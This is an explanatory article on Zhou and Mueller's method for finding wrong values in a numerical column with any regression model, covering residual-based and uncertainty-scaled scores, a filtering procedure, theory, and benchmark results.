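# Zhou and Mueller's method for detecting errors in numerical data with any regression model

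## What problem does the method address, and why were methods for class labels not enough?

Zhou and Mueller's method finds wrong values in a numerical column of a dataset. The user trains a regression model (any model that predicts a number) to predict that column from the other columns. The method then ranks the recorded values by how far they are from the predictions, adjusting for each prediction's uncertainty, and estimates how many are wrong. Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via Any Regression Model*, name faulty sensors, mistakes in entering or processing data, and imperfect human estimates among the sources of such errors. A version of the method is available in cleanlab, the company Cleanlab's open-source Python library for finding faults in datasets.

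### One wrong number

The Cleanlab tutorial *Find Noisy Labels in Regression Datasets* uses the grades of more than 900 students. Each row holds three exam marks, an optional note such as "missed class frequently -10", and a final score. One student has marks of 67, 93 and 93, no note, and a final score of 17.4. A check that every score lies between 0 and 100 would accept this score, even though it is far out of line with the exam marks. A gradient boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) predicts 84.1 from the other columns, so the error can be detected from the gap between the predicted and recorded scores.

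The column being checked, here the final score, is the *response*, written Y. The columns used to predict it are the *covariates*, written X. The *residual* is the absolute difference |y − ŷ| between the recorded value y and the prediction ŷ, here |17.4 − 84.1| = 66.7 points. The cleanlab library uses the term "labels" for the values of the response, a term carried over from classification.

The prediction for a value has to come from a model that was not trained on that value. A flexible model can memorize a wrong value. If the 17.4 is in its training data, it may predict something near 17.4 for that student, which shrinks the residual. Cross-validation avoids this. The user splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a copy of the model on four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted. Every row then has an *out-of-sample prediction*, which is a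 prediction from a copy that did not train on that row.

Cross-validation does not remove errors from the training data, though. The copy of the model that predicted 84.1 was still trained on other students' wrong scores. This is the *contaminated* setting, in which the training data include the errors the user is looking for. In the *clean-trained* setting, the user trains the model on a separate set of correct values and looks for errors elsewhere. Most people with a suspect table are in the contaminated setting, where errors are harder to detect.

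### Why a large residual is not proof

Another student in the same table has exam marks of 97, 0 and 94 and a final score of 73.5. The tutorial's data include the true scores, which confirm that 73.5 is correct. The model's prediction of 63.2 was too low, leaving a residual of 10.3 points, and Cleanlab's code flagged the correct score as a likely error.

Mueller, Kumar and colleagues (2023) list three reasons why a residual may be unusually large in their blog post about the method, *Detecting Errors in Numerical Data via any Regression Model*. The recorded value may be wrong. The model may have predicted badly because the data contain few similar cases, which is *epistemic uncertainty* and would shrink with more data of that kind. Or the response may vary a lot among cases with the same covariates, which is *aleatoric uncertainty* and can't be removed by collecting more of the same data.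 Suppose that teachers could add a discretionary bonus to the scores of students who failed one exam. Those students' scores would then scatter widely around any prediction, so a residual of 10 points would be little evidence of an error. Among students with three solid marks and no bonus, a residual of 10 points might well come from a typing error.

Sorting the table by residual therefore brings to the top both wrong values and correct values that were hard to predict. This does little harm when all values are about equally easy to predict, but it can waste much of a reviewer's time when some regions of the data are sparse or noisy.

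### How to grade a ranking

Such a method mostly produces a list for a person to check, so researchers evaluate how well the list is ordered. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, argue that the top of the list matters most because an analyst would struggle to check even 1% of a dataset with millions of rows.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct value. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. As the reviewer moves down the list, precision is the share of values so far that were wrong, and recall is the share of all errors found so far. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of errors in the data. *Lift at 100* is how many times more common errors are among the top 100 values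 than in the whole dataset. *Lift at the number of errors* is the same measure for a list whose length equals the true number of errors.

These measures can give very different scores to the same ranking. Suppose 50 of 1,000 values are wrong, and a ranking places 50 correct values first, then all 50 errors, then the remaining 900 correct values. AUROC is 0.95, because each error outranks 900 of the 950 correct values. AUPRC is only about 0.31, because the reviewer checks 50 correct values before reaching the first error. Lift at 100 is 10, the highest possible here, while lift at 50, the number of errors, is zero. When errors are rare, AUROC overstates how useful a ranking is to the reviewer, and AUPRC is the better guide.

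### How the problem looks with classes

Cleanlab's researchers already had a workable method for class labels. It uses the probability that a classifier gives to every class. If a photograph is labelled "cat" and the classifier gives 0.03 to cat and 0.95 to dog, the label's *self-confidence* is 0.03, the probability of the recorded class. A value this low is suspicious. A variant, the normalised margin, subtracts the probability of the most likely other class, which gives −0.92. For a blurred photograph, the classifier might instead give 0.45 to cat and 0.50 to dog. The label "cat" still disagrees with the top prediction, but its self-confidence is 0.45, so it ranks much lower among the suspected errors. If the classifier's probabilities are reasonable, the score allows for hard cases without any extra work.

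Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, adds a threshold for each class. As Kuan and Mueller describe it, the threshold is the classifier's average probability for that class across all examples with that label. An example becomes a candidate error if its probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. A probability of 0.6 for "dog" is therefore stronger evidence that an example is a dog if labelled dogs average 0.4 than if they average 0.9.

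Kuan and Mueller tested scores of this kind with five image classifiers on datasets whose true labels were available for checking. They obtained every prediction through five-fold cross-validation on the mislabelled data. With their most accurate classifier, self-confidence had a lift at 100 of 4.99 on a collection of food photographs and 11.10 on one version of the CIFAR-10 image collection with human labelling mistakes. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is and ignores the recorded label, performed poorly overall. Its lift was 5.77 on the CIFAR-10 version, though on the food photographs it was slightly higher than self-confidence's, at 5.37.

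They also found that results on artificially swapped labels did not resemble results on natural mistakes. On a CIFAR-10 version with synthetic errors, entropy had a lift at 100 of 0.10, far worse than picking labels at random. Simulated errors alone are therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a detection method, and the later work on numerical data included a benchmark with real errors.

These methods don't carry over directly to a final score of 17.4. Most regression models return a single prediction, here 84.1, and no probability for 17.4 or any other score. Checking whether the recorded value matches the prediction, as one can with classes, doesn't help either, because almost no recorded score equals its prediction exactly. The reviewer needs to know how large a gap between the two is normal for this particular student, which can't be determined from the prediction of 84.1 alone.

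Zhou and colleagues wanted a procedure that would work with any regressor, including types not yet invented. A method that estimates the whole distribution of the response given the covariates could calculate how probable a recorded value such as 17.4 is, but it would exclude most of the regression software that people already use. Zhou and colleagues also point out that such distributions are difficult to estimate when there are many covariates.

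### Who did the work

Hang Zhou, the first author, and Jane-Ling Wang of the University of California, Davis, wrote the paper with Jing Lei of Carnegie Mellon University and Jonas Mueller and Mayank Kumar of Cleanlab. Mueller co-founded Cleanlab and was its chief scientist. Handshake, a careers network that also supplies training data to AI laboratories, has since bought the company. Northcutt (2026) announced the purchase in January 2026 in *Letter from the CEO* and promised that the library would remain open source. Mueller is now Director of AI Research at Handshake.

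The paper's scope changed slightly before publication. The May 2023 preprint, *Detecting Errors in Numerical Data via any Regression Model*, proposed fitting a model to each column in turn to find wrong values anywhere in a numerical table. That July, the five researchers presented a poster at the *DMLR Workshop* on data-centric machine learning at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. In a blog post on 18 September 2023, Mueller and colleagues announced that the algorithm was in the library.

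A March 2024 revision changed "Numerical Data" in the title to "a Numerical Response", and the journal *Data-centric Machine Learning Research* published the paper in its first volume later that year. The new title is more accurate because the experiments apply the method to only one column per dataset and take the other columns as given. Cleaning a whole table column by column is an extension that the experiments do not cover.

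### Could something simple do the job?

To test how well errors can be detected from a single prediction per row, Zhou and colleagues compared six simple scores on five datasets with real or realistic errors. They fitted several types of regression model by cross-validation to the full data without removing anything first, so the comparison belongs to the contaminated setting. The figures are averages over all datasets and models.

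| Score | What makes a value suspicious | AUPRC | AUROC | Lift at 100 | Lift at number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | A large gap between value and prediction | 0.42 | 0.71 | 5.78 | 4.96 |
| OUTRE | An unusual combination of residual and recorded value, judged by distance to the nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.73 | 5.76 | 4.97 |
| Relative residual | A large gap in proportion to the recorded value | 0.36 | 0.66 | 4.61 | 4.32 |
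| Ten bins treated as classes | Low self-confidence for the recorded bin | 0.31 | 0.66 | 4.85 | 3.01 |
| Local outlier factor | An unusual combination of residual and recorded value, judged by local density | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| Marginal density | A value that is rare in the column as a whole | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.47 |

On average, about 10% of the values in these datasets are wrong, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of roughly 0.10. All six scores do better, and even the weakest, marginal density, has an AUPRC nearly twice as high. Yet errors were on average less common among its top 100 values than in the data as a whole. Marginal density ignores the covariates, so it would flag a 17.4 in a column of student scores around 80, but not an 84 entered as 70. It also flags the correct score of every student who did very badly.

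The ten-bin score directly reuses the methods for classes. Zhou and colleagues cut the range of the response into ten bins, gave each bin a probability proportional to exp(−|ŷ − c|), where c is the centre of the bin, and then ran confident learning as if the bins were classes. The result, 0.31, is well below that of the plain residual, probably because the bin probabilities lack the information that made class probabilities useful for photographs. They depend on the units of measurement. For scores from 0 to 100, a prediction of 84.1 puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the bin from 80 to 90, but if all the scores are divided by 100, the same formula spreads the probability almost evenly over the ten bins. The probabilities also don't reflect how predictable a given student is, since two students with the same ŷ get the same ones.

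Dividing by the recorded value has its own defect. If a true 84.1 becomes 17.4 in the table, the relative residual is 66.7/17.4, or about 3.8. If a true 17.4 becomes 84.1, it is 66.7/84.1, or about 0.8. The two mistakes are equally large, but the first gets a score nearly five times as high.

That left the residual and OUTRE almost tied, with OUTRE slightly ahead on AUROC. Zhou and colleagues concluded that no alternative was consistently better than the residual and made it the baseline for their other experiments. That was reasonable because the residual is simpler, but the comparison leaves out their own two scores, so it doesn't show how those rank against OUTRE (a version of which cleanlab uses as a faster option). It also reports only averages, which can hide differences between datasets. All six scores use the prediction ŷ but don't account for how far that particular prediction can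 be trusted.

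## How do the scores and the filtering procedure work?

A large residual can come from a wrong value, sparse data or a noisy response. To account for the last two, Zhou, Mueller and their co-authors estimate how uncertain the prediction is at each point and divide the residual by that estimate. They call the result a *veracity score*, though a higher score means a more suspicious value.

### The two scores

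Each score combines the residual |y − ŷ| with two estimates, u and σ.

The estimate u measures epistemic uncertainty using *bootstrap* resampling. The user draws rows from the dataset at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and fits a fresh copy of the model to it. Each sample can repeat some rows and omit others, so the copies differ. After B rounds there are B predictions for the same point, and u is their standard deviation. It is small when the dataset has many similar points and tends to be larger when it has few, because adding or removing one row can then change the prediction a lot.

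The estimate σ measures aleatoric uncertainty. The user fits a second regression model to predict the size of the residual from the covariates, and σ is that model's prediction at x. If discretionary bonuses make the final scores of students who failed an exam scatter by about 8 points, σ should be about 8 for those students. Adding a column that records the bonuses would reduce σ because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, extra covariates can explain some of the scatter.

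The *arithmetic score* divides the residual by the sum of the two estimates, and the *geometric score* divides it by their geometric mean:

- arithmetic score = |y − ŷ| / (u + σ)
- geometric score = |y − ŷ| / √(uσ)

All the quantities are in the units of the response, so the units cancel, and it makes no difference whether the teacher marks out of 100 or out of 1. Here is what happens to a residual of 4 under different uncertainties:

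| u | σ | Arithmetic score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.07 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 3.85 | 20 |

When both uncertainties are substantial, both scores fall to about a quarter of their value at u = σ = 0.5. When u is 0.04, the arithmetic score is slightly lower than at u = σ = 0.5, but the geometric score is two and a half times as high. If the estimate of u dropped to 0.01, the geometric score would double to 40, while the arithmetic score would rise only to 3.96. The geometric score is therefore unstable whenever one estimate is close to zero, which can happen by chance if the user runs only a few bootstrap rounds. The geometric score can also be undefined, because some regression models, such as a straight line, can predict a negative residual size.

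The estimates don't separate the two uncertainties as cleanly as their names suggest. The second model trains on actual residuals, which contain the first model's mistakes as well as the scatter in the response. In a sparse region both u and σ tend to be high, so the arithmetic score counts part of the epistemic uncertainty twice. But the overlap helps when the first model has the wrong form. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship gives almost the same wrong prediction in every bootstrap round, so u stays small, but the large residuals raise σ.

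Neither score can detect a wrong value that happens to equal the prediction. Suppose half of the students who failed an exam received a 20-point bonus and the other half did not. A typical model would predict a grade midway between the two groups. Every correct grade would have a residual of about 10, while a wrong grade at the midpoint would have a residual of zero, so both of its scores would be zero whatever the denominator.

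### An older idea: the locally weighted residual

Jing Lei, one of Zhou and Mueller's three co-authors, had already divided residuals by their expected size in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), written with four other statisticians and published in a journal in 2018. That paper is about conformal prediction, which uses a model's residuals to build intervals that contain a new value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the basic form of conformal prediction, the intervals are about equally wide everywhere, even if the response is much noisier in some places than in others.

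Lei's group replaced the residual with |y − ŷ| / ρ(x), where ρ(x) estimates the response's mean absolute deviation from its average at x. The simplest way to get ρ is to fit a second model to the absolute residuals, so ρ is essentially the same quantity as σ. They preferred the mean absolute deviation to the standard deviation because it is finite for some heavy-tailed distributions whose standard deviation is not. The scaling is older than their work, and *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) credits it to earlier research on conformal prediction.

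In an example with 1,000 points and noise that grew with x, weighting shortened the average interval from 1.247 to 1.105, while both kinds of interval contained close to 90% of new values. But Lei's group warned that weighting generally lengthens the intervals when the noise level is constant, because estimating ρ adds randomness of its own. The increase was small in their example. Veracity scores should have the same drawback. If all points are equally predictable, the ideal denominator is the same for every point, and differences between the estimated denominators only disturb the ranking by plain residuals, which is already correct.

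The arithmetic score extends the locally weighted residual by including u. With plenty of data, u becomes small and the two scores are nearly the same, so including u should matter most in small datasets and sparse regions.

### Removing the worst values and refitting

In the clean-trained setting, the user only has to compute the scores. Wrong values in the contaminated setting distort every part of a score, because they pull predictions towards themselves, make the bootstrap copies' predictions differ more, and enlarge the residuals used to train the second model. Where errors cluster, σ rises and the scores of those errors fall.

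Zhou and colleagues' answer is to remove the most suspicious points and fit the model again. Since nobody knows in advance how many to remove, the filtering procedure tries a range of percentages up to a maximum that the user sets, which they generally don't expect to exceed 20%. As printed in the paper, it runs as follows:

1. Fit the model by cross-validation on the whole dataset and compute a veracity score for every point.
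2. Remove the k% of points with the highest scores, starting with k = 1.
3. Refit the model by cross-validation on the remaining points.
4. Predict every point in the original dataset, including the removed ones, and compute R².
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each k up to the maximum, and keep the k with the highest R².

The formula is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average recorded value and both sums run over the whole dataset. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, and R² rises from 0.70 at k = 1 to 0.76 at k = 5 and then declines. The procedure then estimates that 5% of the values are wrong and returns the 50 rows with the highest scores. Because k starts at 1, the procedure returns at least 1% of the rows even if the data contain no errors.

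The procedure includes suspected errors when measuring the fit because R² computed only on the remaining points would keep rising as more points were removed, Zhou and colleagues explain. For example, in a hypothetical dataset with no errors, normally distributed residuals and an R² of 0.75, the largest 10% of the residuals account for 44% of the sum of squared residuals. If the user deletes those points and leaves the predictions unchanged, R² on the rest rises to 0.83, even though the model has not improved and the deleted values were correct. Deleting the points with the largest 20% of the residuals raises it to 0.87.

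R² is measured over the whole dataset, so it can rise only if the predictions improve. Removing wrong values should improve them, while removing correct values leaves the model less data to learn from. The best k should therefore be near the point where all the errors have been removed.

That reasoning is plausible, but none of the paper's theorems covers the choice of k, and the reasoning can fail because R² measures how well the model predicts the recorded values, including the wrong ones. Suppose that 10% of the values, scattered at random, are 3 units too high. Given unlimited data, a flexible model that minimizes squared error on all rows would predict 0.3 units too high everywhere, and its mean squared error would exceed the unavoidable noise by 0.81. A model trained only on the correct rows would predict the true average, but its mean squared error would exceed the noise by 0.90, so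 it would have the lower R² despite being the better model. This problem disappears if errors are as often too low as too high. It also matters less in small datasets, where a few wrong values can make the fit erratic, so removing them may still raise R².

### What it costs

Let T be the time needed to fit the model once, and F the number of percentages tried. For each percentage, Zhou and colleagues count one fit of the model, one of the second model and B bootstrap fits, so the total time is F(2 + B)T. Cleanlab's library uses B = 5 by default. With that setting and F = 5, the procedure needs 35 fits, which would take 70 minutes if each fit takes two minutes.

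Trying every whole percentage up to 20 would take 140 fits. The user can avoid this by trying widely spaced percentages first, then searching more finely around the best one. F was usually 4 or 5 in the paper's experiments. Using fewer bootstrap rounds is riskier because with only five, chance alone typically throws a standard deviation off by about a third, if the predictions are roughly normal.

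The formula doesn't quite match the printed procedure. Five-fold cross-validation replaces each fit with five fits on four-fifths of the data, so the formula is too low unless T stands for the whole cross-validation run. The formula also counts more fits than the printed procedure needs, because that procedure computes the scores only once, before any removal. That would take 2 + B fits at the start and one more for each percentage, or 12 in the example above. The figure of 35 assumes new uncertainty estimates at every step. The paper's text, however, recommends re-estimating the uncertainties on the filtered data, and the simulations in the May 2023 preprint, *Detecting Errors in Numerical Data via any Regression Model*, computed the final scores from a model fitted after filtering.

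### When does a wrong value have the larger residual?

The paper's theory compares one correct value with one wrong value. The correct value is f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true average response and ε is ordinary noise. The wrong value is f(x′) + ε′ + e, where e is the error. If the model's predictions equal f exactly, the absolute residuals are |ε| and |ε′ + e|.

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the wrong value has the larger residual at least half the time. The noise must average zero and be most concentrated around zero, the error must be independent of the noise, and |ε′ + e| must *stochastically dominate* |ε|. In the simplest (first-order) form, |ε′ + e| is at least as likely as |ε| to exceed any given threshold. Zhou and colleagues state the theorem for a weaker, third-order form, but their proof requires that the third derivative of the distribution function of |ε| never be negative,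 and normal noise doesn't meet this requirement. The argument does work under second-order dominance, which is stricter than third-order and weaker than first-order.

A chance of one half is no better than random guessing, so Corollary 2 is more informative. It assumes standard normal noise and a constant error a. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance is above one half for any error other than zero and approaches 1 exponentially as a grows. A short derivation gives its exact size. Let Z and Z′ be the noise in the correct and the wrong value. The wrong value has the larger residual when (Z′ + a)² > Z², which is the same as

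(Z′ + a − Z)(Z′ + a + Z) > 0.

The two factors are independent and normal, each with mean a and variance 2. Each is positive with probability p = Φ(a/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and negative with probability q = 1 − p. Their product is positive when they have the same sign, which happens with probability p² + q². This probability is 0.64 for a = 1, 0.86 for a = 2 and 0.97 for a = 3.

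These figures are also the AUROC of the plain residual when the predictions are perfect and the noise is even. Small errors are hard to find even under these conditions. An error as large as the noise's standard deviation gives an AUROC of only 0.64, and better predictions would not raise it. Even at three standard deviations, in a table with 950 correct values and 50 wrong ones, an error would rank below 32 correct values on average.

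Corollary 3 extends these results to a fitted model, provided that its predictions converge to f everywhere as the amount of data grows. This condition is reasonable when the model is trained on clean data, but it can fail when the training data contain errors, as with the model above whose predictions stay 0.3 units too high.

### Does rescaling always help?

Theorem 4 compares the veracity scores with the plain residual. Write r and w for the correct value's residual and its denominator, which is u + σ for the arithmetic score, and r′ and w′ for those of the wrong value. The wrong value gets the higher score when r′/w′ > r/w, or

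r′ > (w′/w) r.

With the plain residual, the condition is r′ > r. If the correct value is more uncertain than the other, w′/w is below 1 and the condition becomes easier to meet. Rescaling then makes the right order at least as likely as before, as the theorem states. The printed proof has a reversed inequality, but the result holds. The same argument works for the geometric score with w = √(uσ).

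If the wrong value is the more uncertain one, however, w′/w is above 1 and the condition is harder to meet. For example, a wrong value with a residual of 4 and a denominator of 4 scores 1, while a correct value with a residual of 3 and a denominator of 1 scores 3. Ranking by the residual alone would have correctly put the wrong value first.

The average result depends on the data. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the points and 3 for the other half, and errors are equally common in both halves. Also assume that the predictions are perfect, so u is zero, and that σ is exactly proportional to the noise. The table gives the chance that the wrong value ranks as more suspicious, for constant errors of 3 and 6 units.

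| Wrong value in | Correct value in | Residual, error of 3 | Arithmetic score, error of 3 | Residual, error of 6 | Arithmetic score, error of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet region | Quiet region | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quiet region | Noisy region | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Noisy region | Quiet region | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Noisy region | Noisy region | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
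| Average (AUROC) | | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

For an error of 3, rescaling improves the ranking of wrong values in the quiet region more than it worsens the ranking of those in the noisy region, so AUROC rises slightly. For an error of 6, the residual already ranks most pairs correctly, so rescaling has less to improve, and AUROC falls slightly even though the uncertainty estimates are perfect.

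Theorem 4 covers only pairs in which the correct value is the more uncertain one. Zhou and colleagues go further when they take it to suggest that their scores outperform the residual when both kinds of uncertainty are present. The proof also doesn't depend on u and σ measuring uncertainty, and would hold for any positive numbers in their place. Experiments are needed to show whether the scores help on a whole dataset.

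### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the covariates are correct. If someone enters an exam mark of 93 as 9.3, the model will predict too low a final score, and the correct final score will look suspicious. The residual can't show which of the two columns contains the mistake. This makes it harder to clean a whole table one column at a time, because each column being checked is also a covariate for the others. The preprint proposed cleaning tables this way without stating the assumption, which the 2024 version does state.

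The method also assumes that the errors are not systematically biased. Suppose one of ten thermometers always reads three degrees too high, and a column in the table identifies the thermometer. A model trained on these data will learn to add three degrees for that thermometer, so the residuals of its wrong readings will be no larger than those of the other thermometers' readings. Zhou and colleagues concede that their method will not outperform the plain residual on such errors, which they believe no statistical procedure can detect. That is too pessimistic for the clean-trained setting, where the predictions of a model trained on correct readings would differ by about three degrees from every reading of the faulty thermometer. In the contaminated setting, the table itself contains nothing to compare those readings with.

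## How well does the method find errors in simulated and real data?

Zhou and colleagues tested their scores on simulated data and on five datasets with reference values. When the models were trained on clean data, the arithmetic score nearly always ranked errors better than the residual did, often by a wide margin. When the training data contained the errors, the gains were small, and on two of the five datasets no score did much better than guessing.

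### Simulations with a clean-trained model

Zhou and colleagues drew 200 points per dataset, added a constant shift of 1, 2 or 3 units in either direction to 10% of the responses, and averaged the results of 50 runs.

The *uneven* setting has both kinds of uncertainty. The response depends on one of five covariates, and only 10% of the points have low values of that covariate, so the model has little data there. When the covariate is above 0.5, as it is for 45% of the points, the response splits at random into two branches that end up 4 units apart. Some errors in this region are undetectable because, where the branches are 3 units apart, a shift of 3 moves a value from the lower branch exactly onto the upper one.

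In the *linear* setting, the response is a weighted sum of the covariates plus noise of constant variance, so the plain residual should do best. If the 0.5 in the paper's noise formula is a variance, as the notation suggests, a shift of 1 equals 1.4 standard deviations. The residual's AUROC would then be only 0.73, even with perfect predictions.

To decide which points to flag, Zhou and colleagues used conformal outlier detection. It needs a *calibration set* of correct values, separate from the training data. The standard version works like this:

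1. Fit the model to the training set and compute a score for every calibration point.
2. Give each test point a p-value, (1 + the number of calibration points that score at least as high) / (1 + the size of the calibration set).
3. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With 200 test points and a target of 10%, find the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × i/200, and flag the i points with the smallest p-values.

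The target applies to the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged points that are not errors. *Power* is the share of errors that the procedure flags. The table shows the power for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with clean training and calibration data.

| Shift | Uneven, residual | Uneven, arithmetic score | Linear, residual | Linear, arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
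| −3 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| −2 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The geometric score did about as well as the arithmetic score, and positive shifts gave similar results. But the gain in the uneven setting depends on the model. The preprint reports that with LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, the result rose from 0.40 to 0.59 at a shift of −3, and fell from 0.94 to 0.92 in the linear setting.

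The false discovery rates in the random forest experiment ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, always above the target. Araz and Spannowsky (2026) explain in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* that, with clean calibration data, the rate should be at most the target times the share of correct test points, which is 9% here. They also explain that this guarantee needs the "1 +" in the p-value. Zhou and colleagues' printed algorithm omits it, so a test point that outscores the whole calibration set gets a p-value of zero and the procedure always flags it. At least one correct value will outscore the whole set in 180/380, or 47%, of runs. This probably explains why the rates were highest at a shift of 1, where the procedure flagged few real errors.

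Zhou and colleagues also compared their scores with conformal scores that use an estimate of the response's whole distribution. This comparison used the uneven setting and, apparently, clean-trained models. The arithmetic score had the highest AUPRC at five of the six shifts. At a shift of −2, its AUPRC was 0.80, against 0.49 for the residual and at most 0.40 for the distribution-based scores. The exception was a shift of 3, where one distribution-based score reached 0.94 and the arithmetic score reached 0.89. At shifts of −3 and 3, the residual had a higher AUROC than the arithmetic score but a lower AUPRC. Rescaling therefore made the top of the list more accurate but moved some errors further down, as one would expect for errors in the noisy region.

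### When the calibration data contain errors

Zhou and colleagues repeated the conformal experiment with errors in 10% of the training and calibration data. Power was at most 0.06 for every score, and they concluded that the conformal method fails in this case.

This result is little evidence about the quality of the scores, because even a perfect score would have failed. The procedure flags test points that differ from the calibration data, and here both sets contain the same kind and share of errors. On average, about one test point per run scores higher than every calibration point by chance. If that point is one of the 20 errors, power is 0.05, roughly the value measured in the experiment.

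A different cut-off would have worked better. Suppose a perfect score ranks all 20 calibration errors above all 180 correct values. A correct test value then has a p-value of at least 21/201, or 0.104, while an error's p-value is equally likely to be any multiple of 1/201 from 1/201 to 21/201. Flagging values with p-values at or below 0.05 would catch nearly half of the errors with no false alarms. The p-values also preserve the order of the underlying scores, apart from ties, so contaminated calibration has almost no effect on a reviewer who works down a ranked list.

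Later research supports this more favourable view. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that contamination makes conformal tests too cautious when outliers in the calibration set tend to score higher than normal points. Their experiments on nine datasets showed the same pattern. They also compared two ways to recover the lost power. One removes the highest-scoring calibration points without checking them, and the other has a person label the top 50 and removes only the confirmed outliers.

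On six image collections with 5% contamination and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate averaged 0.4% with the untouched calibration set and 3.6% when points were removed without checking. With the 50 labels, the rate was 0.8% and power was 79% higher than with the untouched set. A perfectly clean set raised power by 96%. A small amount of checking therefore recovers much of the power lost to contamination, at least when contamination is half the level in Zhou and colleagues' simulations.

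Removing values without checking them is a problem because some correct values also have high scores. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, showed that trimming helps when the score removes far more wrong values than correct ones and a correct value's chance of removal doesn't depend on its residual. Veracity scores violate the second condition because they include the residual. Wang favours scores based on the covariates alone, but these can't detect errors that affect only the response, which are the errors Zhou and colleagues want to find. Their filtering procedure can still be used for refitting a model, but calibrating a conformal test on the filtered data is likely to cause extra false alarms.

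### Filtering the simulated data

In the contaminated setting, Zhou and colleagues use filtering instead. They applied it to the same two kinds of simulated data, with LightGBM and cross-validation. The table shows AUPRC before and after filtering. A random ranking would score about 0.10.

| Shift | Uneven, residual | Uneven, arithmetic score | Linear, residual | Linear, arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
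| 3 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.59 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.27 |

Filtering clearly helped when errors were large, and it helped the residual about as much as it helped the arithmetic score. Zhou and colleagues describe a general improvement, but in the uneven setting all three scores got slightly worse at a shift of 1. The arithmetic score still led the residual in the uneven setting, but by only 0.03 at a shift of 3, and the residual led by the same amount in the linear setting. Zhou and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages.

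Zhou and Mueller also point out that the procedure removed a share of the data close to the true error rate of 10%, with averages from 9.6% to 15.4%. This is weak evidence that it can estimate how many errors there are. If the maximum was 20%, choosing a whole percentage at random would remove 10.5% on average. At a shift of −1 in the uneven setting, filtering by the residual removed 11.3% of the points, but only about 15% of those were errors.

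The figures for the linear setting at a shift of 3 must be a misprint, because the shares removed and the error rates left behind are identical to those at a shift of 1. They imply that about 8% of the remaining values were wrong, compared with about 2.6% at a shift of −3.

### Five datasets with reference values

For the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues collected datasets that have both a recorded value and a more reliable reference value for each row.

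| Dataset | Response | Recorded value | Reference value | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air CO | Carbon monoxide level | Cheap sensor prone to drift | Certified analyser | 5.13% |
| Metaphor novelty | How novel a two-word metaphor is | Average of five crowdworkers' ratings | Expert rating | 6.55% |
| Stack Exchange politeness | How polite a request is | One of five ratings, picked at random | Median of the five | 11.86% |
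| Wikipedia politeness | How polite a request is | One of five ratings, picked at random | Median of the five | 22.96% |
| Telomere | Simulated laboratory measurement | True value plus simulated error | True value | 4.66% |

The telomere data are simulated measurements of the protective ends of chromosomes, so only four of the datasets contain natural errors. In the politeness data, the recorded rating is picked at random from the same ratings used to compute the median. It equals the median at least one time in five, and those rows can never count as errors. A rating far from the median may also be an honest difference of opinion.

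None of the datasets came with a list of errors. Zhou and colleagues plotted the differences between reference and recorded values and set the cut-off for an error where the differences became unusually large. Mistakes below the cut-off count as correct values, so the benchmark measures how well a method finds large mistakes.

The two versions of the paper describe the Wikipedia covariates differently but report identical results. They are counts of short word sequences in the preprint and the same numerical text embeddings as for Stack Exchange in the 2024 version.

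### Results with clean-trained models

The next table shows how much the arithmetic score's AUPRC exceeded the residual's for models trained on correct values. The ensemble is a weighted combination of the other three models.

| Dataset | LightGBM | Neural network | Random forest | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air CO | 38% | 13% | 42% | 139% |
| Metaphor novelty | 65% | 63% | 93% | 65% |
| Stack Exchange politeness | 12% | 13% | 11% | 2% |
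| Wikipedia politeness | 14% | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Telomere | 1% | −1% | 4% | 0% |

The arithmetic score won 19 of the 20 comparisons. The geometric score did even better on metaphor novelty, with gains of up to 114%, but was as much as 16% worse than the residual on the telomere data.

Zhou and colleagues published only relative gains, so a large gain could reflect a very low starting point. Some absolute figures can be recovered from the gains in lift at 100, because that measure compares whole numbers of errors among the top 100 values. For the Air CO ensemble, the arithmetic score's gain of 156.76% is only possible if the residual found 37 errors and the arithmetic score found 95. With LightGBM, the same reasoning gives a rise from 50 to 72 on Air CO and from 40 to 62 on metaphor novelty. The rise was from 87 to 100 on Wikipedia and from 97 to 100 on telomere, where the residual left little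 room for improvement.

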